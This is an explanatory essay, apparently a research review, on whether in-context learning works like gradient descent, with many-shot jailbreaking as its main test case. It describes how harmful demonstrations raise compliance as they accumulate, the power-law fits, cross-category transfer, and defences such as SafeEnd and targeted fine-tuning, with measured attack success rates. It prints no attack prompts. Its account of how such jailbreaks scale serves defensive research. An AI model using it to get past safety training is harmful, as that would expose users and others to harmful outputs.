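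Just as the update depends on the query, each new token a model writes needs its own update. Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, approximate these updates with one fixed "thought patch", which they fit by least squares to the updates for a collection of representative tokens. For the bias, the best fit is the average of the individual corrections. A fixed patch is much more like fine-tuning than a stream of temporary updates is, but its accuracy depends on how much the individual updates have in common. It would be fair to call a prompt full of harmful demonstrations temporary fine-tuning if it led to nearly the same update for every harmful request, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

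### A gradient of what?

The other doubt concerns the word "gradient". Dherin and colleagues add the context's tokens $c_1,c_2,\dots$ one at a time and record the altered weights after each, $W_1,W_2,\dots$ They then show that each move is a step of gradient descent:

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$$

The learning rate $h$ is $1/\|A(x)\|^2$. The matrix $\Delta_i$ is $-1/h$ times the change in the weights caused by token $c_{i+1}$. The trace multiplies the matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds the results, so the loss $L_i$ is linear in $W$ and its gradient is $\Delta_i$ for every $W$. The loss is therefore defined using the same weight change it is supposed to explain.

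Any sequence of weight changes can be written as steps of gradient descent. Suppose a single weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −2 because somebody rolled dice. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-5W$ and the second is a gradient step on $7W$, even though no learning has taken place. A linear loss like these has no lowest point, so there is no solution for the process to approach.

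The squared error in the regression example is different because the examples determine it before the first step. Its first gradient must be −5 and its second −3.75, so a network that produced other numbers would not be doing gradient descent on it. A comparable claim about jailbreaks would have to specify the loss in advance. The obvious candidate is the negative log-likelihood of the compliant responses in the prompt, which Chen and colleagues assume when they treat many-shot jailbreaking as malicious fine-tuning. The theorems do not establish that a language model trained on text descends that loss, or any other chosen in advance, when it reads a prompt.

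## Whether trained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent

The regression proofs support only the weak version of the first premise, that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a prompt's examples. Shen and colleagues tested the strong version, that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. A network trained and tested only on regression examples can be expected to learn a regression method, but a language model is trained only to predict the next token of web pages, code and books.

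Language models can do regression from a prompt. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave twelve models 50 numerical examples and asked for the next value. On a linear task where only one of three inputs mattered, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, against 0.12 for ordinary linear regression and 5.32 for a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. But this accuracy doesn't show which method a model uses, because gradient descent run for long enough and solving the equations directly both produce good answers.

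### Looking for the construction in real weights

The key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction consist almost entirely of zeros. Shen and colleagues calculated how many zeros the construction would require in LLaMA-7B, an open language model whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers. If inputs and labels were each that long, only 4,096 of the 67 million entries in each matrix would differ from zero. About three quarters of the value matrix would also be zeros. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

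This doesn't prove much, because the number of zeros in a matrix depends on the coordinates used for the activations. If we rotate the coordinates and adjust every matrix to match, the construction computes exactly the same function, but its matrices have almost no zeros. We have little reason to expect training to arrive at the coordinates in which they have many.

Shen and colleagues also point out that the construction's weights fix the number of examples, $N$, through the step size $\eta/N$, although real prompts vary in length. This is a fair objection to linear attention but a weaker one to ordinary attention, where the softmax averages over the examples however many there are.

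### The order argument

Their best-known argument concerns the order of the demonstrations. Suppose a training algorithm $A$ takes the demonstrations in an order $\sigma$ and produces weights $A(\sigma)$. If it meets their strict standard of equivalence, the prompted model (left) and the retrained model (right) agree on every query $x$:

$$M_{\theta_0}(\sigma,x)=M_{A(\sigma)}(x)$$

Write this down for two orders of the same demonstrations and subtract:

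$$M_{\theta_0}(\sigma_1,x)-M_{\theta_0}(\sigma_2,x)=M_{A(\sigma_1)}(x)-M_{A(\sigma_2)}(x)$$

So an equivalent algorithm must be exactly as sensitive to the order of examples as the prompted model is. Full-batch gradient descent is not sensitive to order, because it averages the gradients of all the examples before each update. But *Order Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, so in-context learning is not full-batch gradient descent.

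The proof is valid, but it rules out only exact full-batch gradient descent. Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each example or small batch, so its result depends on their order. Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$, a single weight that starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Full-batch descent moves the weight to 0.3 in either order. Descent on one example at a time ends at 0.52 if $(1,2)$ comes first and at 0.56 if $(2,2)$ does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, and add that Dai and colleagues had already applied gradient descent sequentially. The proof also assumes exact equality, so a model that did full-batch descent with a slight extra sensitivity to position would fail the test, just as a model that did nothing like gradient descent would.

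The size of the order effects is therefore what matters. Shen and colleagues took eight demonstrations from AG News, a news-classification dataset, and presented them to LLaMA-7B in ten orders. They computed how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied from order to order and combined the results into one score. They did the same for copies of the model fine-tuned on the eight examples with stochastic gradient descent or with Adam, a refinement of it. The prompted model was much more sensitive to order than any of the fine-tuned copies. They found the same with Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

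This extends the argument to the usual variants of gradient descent. However, Shen and colleagues trained the fine-tuned copies for 200 passes through the examples and measured them every 20 passes, while a prompted model reads its demonstrations once. Since the fine-tuned copies became less sensitive during training, a comparison after a single pass might have shown a smaller gap.

Order effects also depend on prompt length. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling matters less in long prompts than in short ones. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reproduces this for tasks without reasoning, but finds that when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning, accuracy varies more between five random orders as the number of demonstrations grows. Results with eight demonstrations may therefore be weak evidence about a jailbreak with 256,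 and these experiments did not measure refusals.

### Comparing what the two methods do

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight demonstrations in its prompt to those of copies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. They measured how many of the ten most likely tokens the two versions shared. As a baseline, they compared two prompts that contained the same demonstrations in different orders. The two prompted versions shared more of their top ten tokens than a prompted version and a fine-tuned one did. This was still true when fine-tuning changed only the value matrix of a single layer, which is where von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores its linear model.

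Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. With eight examples, its accuracy was 0.42 on AG News and 0.49 on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With 512 examples, it was 0.69 and 0.75, which Shen and colleagues call comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

Shen and colleagues report a weakness in their comparison of top tokens. Two fine-tuned copies that differed only in learning rate and number of passes also usually had little overlap, so the low overlap between fine-tuning and prompting is only weak evidence that prompting doesn't work by gradient descent.

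Dai and colleagues had found the opposite, that prompting and fine-tuning change a model's internal activity in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues re-examined the scores behind that finding. Let $z$ be the output of an attention layer when the model sees only the question, and $z_{\text{ICL}}$ and $z_{\text{FT}}$ the outputs after prompting and after fine-tuning. The natural measure is the cosine similarity between the two changes, $z_{\text{ICL}}-z$ and $z_{\text{FT}}-z$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. But Dai and colleagues scaled each output vector to length one before subtracting.

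The scaling creates similarity out of nothing. Suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ to $z$ and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. Random vectors with many components are nearly perpendicular, so $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the changes are proportional to $r-z$ and $r'-z$. Both now contain $-z$, and their similarity is

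$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|}=\frac{\|z\|^2}{4\|z\|^2}=\frac14$$

Two changes with nothing in common therefore score 0.25. Deutch and colleagues measured averages of 0.187 with the scaling and 0.102 without it on six classification tasks in a real model with 1.3 billion weights.

They then ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. On four of five tasks it scored at least as high as the trained model, for instance 0.09 against 0.05 on SST-2. On a second score, which compares changes in attention patterns, the trained model did much better on one task (0.31 against 0.05), but the differences on the others were small. So most of the similarity that Dai and colleagues reported probably comes from the architecture and the scoring rather than from learning.

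Deutch and colleagues have a further objection, which seems to me the most fundamental in this literature because it doesn't depend on any choice of score.

When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, a constraint called layer causality. In fine-tuning, the error is computed at the output, and the update to each layer depends on all the layers above it. To carry out gradient descent on the model's own weights while the model reads a prompt, an early layer would therefore need the results of computations that haven't happened yet.

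Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using only the error in that layer's own prediction of the next token. Its effects resembled those of prompting more closely, with average similarity rising from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention. Both similarities are still low, and the variant's larger updates may account for some of the increase.

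Layer causality is a problem for Chen and colleagues' account of many-shot jailbreaking, because their formula takes the gradient with respect to the language model's own weights. The regression construction avoids this problem because the model being trained is a small linear one, whose errors a layer can compute itself.

### The same data in a prompt and in training

If a model learned from examples in its prompt the same way it learns from training on them, it would generalize the same way in both cases. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using invented facts that could not have appeared in its pretraining data.

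One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For the celebrities being tested, the training text gives the name before the description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, its accuracy was close to zero, well below chance, because some other celebrities' names appeared after their descriptions in training and the fine-tuned model always chose those names. The near-zero accuracy therefore understates what the model learned, but the two methods clearly led to different answers.

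The gap was smaller when the facts were a hundred comparisons between things with nonsense names. It was also smaller in a larger dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories. There, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversed facts, presumably because related facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. Prompting still did better overall, though it hardly helped with categories about which the articles gave only one fact. Lampinen and colleagues also closed the gap by putting the data in the prompt, having a model write out what followed from it, and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Gradient descent can evidently store a reversed fact stated in the training text, but is much worse at deriving one.

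Fine-tuning does better on other tasks. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a formal grammar. They checked whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every model exceeded 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example). With 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The two methods did equally well on languages with altered grammars, and both succeeded only with the smallest alteration.

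Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the same strings are easy or hard for both methods. With few examples they often are, but the correlation tends to fall as the number of examples grows and both methods improve. This is a problem for an argument about many-shot jailbreaking, which depends on the two methods being similar when there are many examples.

Prompting and fine-tuning also have different effects inside the model. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025), which shares two authors with the LLaMA-7B study, gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models the same demonstrations either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. The outputs of the attention layers differed most in the middle of the network. The paper also tested an extra training step before ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce, without a prompt, the activations it had with one. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B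 with four examples.

| Task | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Matching activations, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| True-or-false questions (StrategyQA) | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 87.7% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Other science questions (QASC), after training on SciQ | 56.5% | 76.5% | 79.4% |

The extra stage adds something in all four rows, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't already produce the activations that a prompt produces. Because the extra stage is also gradient descent, gradient descent can find weights that reproduce much of a prompt's effect, but it doesn't find them when trained on the correct responses alone.

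A recent attempt at unification is easy to misread in this connection. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure how many bits a dataset saves a model in predicting new data, whether the dataset is in the context or in the weights. In both cases the average saving obeys the same equation:

$$\text{saving}=\text{information stored}+\text{prior repair}-\text{decoding loss}$$

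Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as which format an answer takes, and even uninformative examples can provide it. Decoding loss is the part of its stored information that the model fails to extract. The equation holds for any model and any task, so it can't be evidence that two methods share a mechanism. It does allow a fair comparison between them, and which one does better depends on the data. In predicting air pressure on aerofoils, a trained model did better than an in-context learner when both had 128 designs, but with 32 designs the in-context learner did better in two runs out of three.

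### Newton's method

Even on linear regression, trained transformers may not be using gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares the successive layers of trained transformers with the successive steps of gradient descent and of Iterative Newton, a method that also uses the curvature of the error. The number of Newton steps that best matched a layer grew linearly with the layer's depth, while the number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially.

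Both can be true, as the earlier example with the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ shows. Each gradient step there leaves 75 per cent of the remaining distance to the right weight, whereas each iteration of iterative Newton squares the remaining fraction. Starting from the result of one gradient step, Newton leaves 56 per cent after one iteration, 32 per cent after two and 10 per cent after three. Gradient descent needs two, four and eight steps in total to get as close. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't take many small steps, so it makes sense for training to find something faster. These networks, too, had learned regression and not language.

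### Induction heads

Research on language models themselves has suggested other mechanisms for learning from prompts. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after it will come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning. Part of the evidence was that they appear during training around when models begin to predict the 500th token of a text much better than the 50th.

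Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, show that this measure is a poor guide to learning from demonstrations. They disabled attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and tested the models on prompts with ten demonstrations. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, as long as they spared the induction heads that also perform the function described next.

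### Task vectors

The heads that mattered most in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments carry a function vector, or task vector, which represents the task the demonstrations have in common. Researchers find these heads by recording each head's average output on prompts for a task, inserting that output into a prompt with shuffled labels, and checking whether the right answer becomes more likely. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy substantially, and more so in larger models. Many of them began training as induction heads and later became function vector heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

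*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. The same task vector works for many queries, so it resembles fine-tuning more than the implicit weight updates do, which change with every query. But a task vector specifies a task by being added to the activations, which doesn't require a loss or a gradient.

### A lookup table in the prompt

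*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It studies three models with three to four billion weights as they sort sentences into two classes with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the activations at its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the classes written at the labels, and copy the labels that match.

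Gao and Gao copied activations between prompts that differed in one place. When they replaced a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one fell by 2.87. Copying only the upper layers' attention keys at the label tokens from the altered prompt into the original reproduced 2.35 of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the relative log-probability by only 0.08.

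The lookup resembles a single step of gradient descent from a starting weight of zero. Both produce a sum of labels weighted by how similar each example is to the query, although the lookup also includes a softmax. The use of errors would distinguish gradient descent from a lookup, because an example that the model already gets right should then count for less. Nothing in the circuit appears to reduce the weight of such examples.

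The circuit also differs from gradient descent, which would learn something from every example. Its reading heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label until some label has occurred at least twice. About two dozen other heads counteract a preference for the most recent label, which the model favours without them. Order effects can therefore arise from the balance between groups of heads, without a sequence of training steps. These results cover two classes and up to twelve demonstrations, a very different setting from a prompt with hundreds of harmful exchanges.

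### What survives of the first premise

The first premise is false if it means that learning from a prompt is exactly equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. The celebrity dataset is enough to show this, because it gives opposite results when the information is in the prompt and when it is in the weights. Each layer might still make some small correction of its own as it processes the prompt, but the measured similarities give this looser version little support.

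The evidence does support the much weaker claim that showing a model demonstrations and training it on them often move its answers in the same direction. In the simplest cases, the effect of a prompt also has the form of one gradient step. It is therefore unsurprising that harmful demonstrations and harmful training data both make models comply with harmful requests. But almost any theory of in-context learning would predict this, including the Bayesian theory, in which the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about what kind of text it is reading.

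We also can't predict from the weaker claim how far an attack will generalise. Lampinen and colleagues found that models draw different inferences from the same facts depending on whether they read them in a prompt or are trained on them. If refusals work similarly, a set of harmful examples could unlock one range of requests when used in a prompt and another when used for fine-tuning. A defence built for the prompt attack might then miss some of the requests that fine-tuning unlocks.

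## What happens as harmful examples accumulate in a prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking is a good test of the claim that prompting and training fail in similar ways. The attack consists entirely of examples, so an experimenter can add more of them, as in training, and measure the effect. If reading the examples works like training on them, the model's harmful behaviour should follow something like a learning curve as examples are added, and safety training and defences should change that curve in ways consistent with training.

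Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 questions it would normally refuse, varied the number of harmful demonstrations before each question into the hundreds, and counted the harmful answers at each number.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
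| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood, which shows the attack making progress even where the counts in the first row suggest it failed.

### The power law

For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations, the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful response follows

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n)\big]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

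The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the curve falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches as $n$ grows. $C$ sets the height of the curve above that level. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$, so researchers refer to the "intercept" and "slope" of the attack.

Suppose the bookshop's assistant refuses to name a murderer, and the harmful response is the name. Let $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$. After one demonstration, the negative log-likelihood of the name is 10, so the assistant gives it about once in 22,000 attempts. After four demonstrations it is 5, or about once in 148 attempts. After 25 it is 2, a probability of 0.14, and after 100 it is 1, a probability of 0.37. Someone who only counted how often the assistant gave the name would see nothing for a while and then a sharp rise, although the same formula holds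 throughout.

If we double $C$ to 20, it takes 400 demonstrations to bring the value down to 1. If we leave $C$ at 10 and halve $\alpha$, it takes 10,000. If $K$ is 3, the probability never exceeds 0.05, however long the prompt. So a defence that raises $C$ only delays the attack, while one that brings $\alpha$ to zero or raises $K$ enough can stop it. The length of the delay also depends on $\alpha$, because doubling $C$ multiplies the required number of demonstrations by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 in this example but 1,024 if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

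The example is simpler than most of the real measurements because the response is a single name. Anil and colleagues measured the probability of particular written answers, many of them long, and for the questions in the table the negative log-likelihood was in the hundreds. Even a model that always complied would almost never produce exactly those words. The curve can therefore fall because the model becomes more willing to comply, which is a failure of safety training, but it can also fall without such a failure if the model gets better at predicting how the demonstrations' author writes.

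### Why the same curve appears in harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks, which they took as a hint that the harmful and harmless cases have related mechanisms. They tested the pretrained model from which Claude 2.0 was made on six harmless datasets, including trivia and logic questions, so the shared form doesn't come from safety training.

But they also showed that such a curve can arise easily. In their simplified model, one attention head averages a noisy vector from each demonstration. The average becomes less noisy as $n$ grows, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A power law can also arise because the softmax always leaves some attention on the marker that opens the text, and the marker's share shrinks roughly as $1/n$ as demonstrations are added. Neither mechanism compares a prediction with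 a label or takes a step to reduce an error, so the power law can't be evidence for gradient descent in particular.

Both mechanisms also give an exponent of 1, but the measured exponents vary. Larger Claude 2.0 models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations. However, a more elaborate formula fitted well with the same exponent for every model size on two harmless benchmarks and an older family of models. The exponent depends partly on the formula used, and two tasks with similar exponents may have little in common.

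### Which examples transfer

An attacker may have no examples of the harmful behaviour they want. Anil and colleagues tested this case by asking about deception after demonstrations on other subjects. Demonstrations only about discrimination had no effect, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. The pattern was mostly the same for the other categories, though the mismatch usually made the attack somewhat less effective.

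This resembles how training data generalises, since a model trained on only one kind of example often learns something specific to it. But it also makes sense if the model is working out what kind of assistant it is imitating. An assistant that discriminates may still be honest, but one that helps with every request, from fraud to weapons, will probably help with deception too.

### What safety training does to the curve

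Anil and colleagues measured the curve as models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both stages raised the intercept, making the models less likely to give a harmful answer without demonstrations, but neither reduced the exponent. They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly after up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them with about 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed and $K$ did not shift noticeably.

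Supervised training of this kind did flatten the curve for *harmless* answers. Demonstrations of these answers no longer made them more likely, because the model had already learned to give them.

These results fit the idea that a prompt resumes training where safety training left off. On this view, the model starts further from compliance after safety training but moves towards it as fast as before. The results fit the Bayesian account equally well. In that account, safety training lowers the initial probability of a compliant assistant, but each demonstration provides as much evidence as before.

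A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. It is less reliable in a model that accepts very long prompts. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the attack with another kind of jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

### A defence that did change the slope

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) obtained a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 training examples. Some contained dozens of harmful or insulting demonstrations followed by an appropriate response, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples.

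On insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is zero to within the error. With 48 demonstrations in the prompt, judges rated 3 or 4 per cent of the model's responses appropriate before the fine-tuning and at least 97 per cent after it. The slope also stopped being negative on two of the three sets of harmful questions. On the third it was still −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin there at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times as much text as they could test, but well within the context windows of many current models.

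To explain why this worked when the earlier training had not, Ackerman and Panickssery point to their training examples, half of which used unfamiliar labels for the speakers. They included these because a company that hosts a model can strip the standard labels out of a user's text, which forces an attacker to invent new ones. They report that without such examples, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. They also used much longer attacks in training than Anil and colleagues did, and tested only one small model, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

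The fine-tuned model learned a new task from examples as well as the original did. Anil and colleagues had warned that blocking many-shot jailbreaking might damage useful in-context learning, but in this model, at least, training could remove most of the jailbreaking without visibly harming the useful learning. The two could still share most of their mechanism, but they must differ in some way.

### How newer models fare

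When Anthropic published the attack in April 2024, it said it had briefed other developers and added mitigations to its own systems. Later models are generally harder to jailbreak this way. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 with 256 demonstrations, compared with 39.5 per cent for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

The attack still works on newer models, though. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. In every model, success rose with the number of harmful demonstrations and with their share of the prompt. The results are success rates, which don't show whether newer models have a smaller exponent or only a higher intercept.

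### The drift from refusal to compliance

Anil and colleagues mostly described how models behave under the attack. Chen and colleagues looked at activations to support their view that many-shot jailbreaking is "implicit malicious fine-tuning". They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a harmful question and recorded the activations at the question's last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted the results on two axes computed from separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations.

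With one demonstration, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved closer to those of harmless prompts as demonstrations were added, and lay entirely among them by 16. Chen and colleagues conclude that each demonstration adds a small shift in the same direction, much as each training step adds to a change in the weights.

The axes separate prompts that a model should refuse from prompts that it should answer. One would expect a question to move from the first side to the second as the model stops refusing it, whatever causes the change, so the drift isn't evidence for fine-tuning in particular. A stronger test would fine-tune the model on the same demonstrations, measure the resulting shift at the same token, and check whether it has the same direction as the shift caused by the prompt. Chen and colleagues instead derive this agreement mathematically.

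### The derivation

Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the activation at a query $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th harmful demonstration. In this notation, Chen and colleagues write the activation after reading $N$ demonstrations as

$$Z^*(x;\theta):=Z(x;\;\theta-\eta\,\bar g),\qquad \bar g=\frac{g_1+\dots+g_N}{N}$$

For a small learning rate $\eta$, a first-order approximation gives the shift:

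$$Z^*(x;\theta)-Z(x;\theta)\approx-\frac{\eta}{N}\big(J_x g_1+\dots+J_x g_N\big)$$

The matrix $J_x$ describes how the query's activation changes with each weight. Each term in the sum is the change in that activation from a gradient step on one demonstration. Chen and colleagues say this "elegantly proves" that reading the examples shifts the activation in the same way that training on them would.

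The approximation is correct, but it only describes training. The first line *defines* $Z^*$ as the activation of a model whose weights have taken a gradient step, and the prompt appears nowhere in it. If $C$ is the prompt's demonstrations, the claim requires a different equation:

$$Z(C,x;\theta)\approx Z(x;\;\theta-\eta\,\bar g)$$

The derivation assumes this first premise of the argument without proving it. The premise would be false for a model that ignores everything before the final question. Training would shift that model's activations as the approximation predicts, but a prompt full of demonstrations would not shift them at all.

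Chen and colleagues also invoke the implicit weight update theorem, which doesn't establish that the update lowers the loss on the harmful responses.

The same expansion appears in a paper they cite, *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), which uses it for a more modest purpose. *COLD-Steer* aims to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. It estimates how a gradient step on a few examples would change the activations, then adds that change while the model runs. The method has to compute gradients to do this, and the paper lists ordinary prompting as a separate technique. The method imitates a gradient step and doesn't need to assume that a model already takes one whenever it reads examples.

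The formula also doesn't explain why the attack grows stronger with more demonstrations. It divides the sum of the gradients by the number of demonstrations, $N$, so it describes one step along their average. Suppose every demonstration has the same gradient, and a step on it lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.5. The formula predicts a drop of 0.5 with one demonstration and $\tfrac{1}{16}\times16\times0.5$, which is still 0.5, with 16. More demonstrations make the average less noisy but don't make the step longer. Chen and colleagues' formula for actual fine-tuning doesn't divide by $N$, so it would give a drop of 8 with 16 demonstrations. Explaining the stronger attack would require the undivided sum or a learning rate that rises with $N$, and the derivation justifies neither.

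### A refusal after the question

Chen and colleagues reasoned from their account that if harmful demonstrations amount to harmful training, a demonstration of refusal should amount to corrective training. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal to every prompt, between the user's question and the model's response.

It works remarkably well. The table gives the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

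| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper reports these results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere gives 63.5 per cent as Llama's peak at 64 demonstrations and 39.5 per cent as Qwen's rate at 256. SafeEnd hardly affected ordinary abilities. Llama's score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and the model refused harmless questions about as often as before.

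The explanation is harder to accept. Chen and colleagues describe two shifts that add up at the query $x$:

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

But attention runs only backwards, and the added refusal comes after the query, so it doesn't change the query's activations in any layer, and $\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is exactly zero at the query. Anil and colleagues used the same property to save computation. They measured every answer in a prompt with many demonstrations in one pass, because nothing later in the prompt could affect an earlier answer.

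The refusal can change the activations where the response begins, and perhaps Chen and colleagues' equation should refer to that position. If so, the defence leaves the query where the attack put it and influences the answer from a later point in the text, rather than pulling the query back into the region of refused requests, which is how they describe it.

Their own test of placement supports this reading. With the refusal at the start of the prompt, where it could affect the query's activations, the attack on Llama succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 42.5 per cent with the refusal in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2 per cent with it at the end, where it couldn't affect those activations.

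Chen and colleagues attribute the strong effect of a single refusal to the unusually large and focused gradient that refusals produce in a safety-trained model. If so, ten refusals should do more than one, but an older defence that inserts ten into the prompt only reduced the attack success rate on Llama from 63.5 to 55.0 per cent. Anil and colleagues had found a similarly small effect on Claude 2.0. Twenty refusals at the start of a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations cut the success rate from 61 to 54 per cent, whereas written warnings before and after the attack cut it to 2 per cent. A warning isn't a demonstration, so position probably matters more here than resemblance to training data.

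SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two other attacks to zero in all four models. Those attacks use a conversation that gradually escalates or adapts, rather than a long list of demonstrations. This makes the defence more useful, but it also suggests that the defence doesn't depend on the mechanism that inspired it.

A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to the most recent text in the prompt. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in different orders. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, 19 for Llama-3.1-8B and 13 for OLMo 3.1 32B, but made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-20B. The same bias would make a refusal immediately before the response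 unusually effective. This explains SafeEnd without reference to gradients, though it doesn't rule out gradient descent, since training on one example at a time can also favour the latest examples.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

A harmful demonstration shows both that the assistant complied and that the request was harmful. If every demonstration in a prompt is harmful, researchers can't tell which of these the model picks up. Dai and Patel separated the two by mixing in harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request. They tested the same four models on 1,404 harmful questions, each with two random selections of demonstrations.

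With the total number of demonstrations fixed, compliance in Llama, OLMo and Gemma generally rose with the share that were harmful. If these models had learned only that "the assistant complies", harmless demonstrations would have had the same effect as harmful ones. Compliance in GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, although a large enough sample still showed a difference. The results were similar when the harmless requests were rewritten versions of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure, so Llama, OLMo and Gemma were responding to more than style.

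In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded nearly the opposite, that context length matters more than content. Dai and Patel capped the length of each demonstration and still found that content made a large difference, so this conclusion is hard to accept as a general rule. Length may also matter, especially in prompts much longer than the ones Dai and Patel used.

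To measure the effect of harmless demonstrations, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32 and fitted the formula

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

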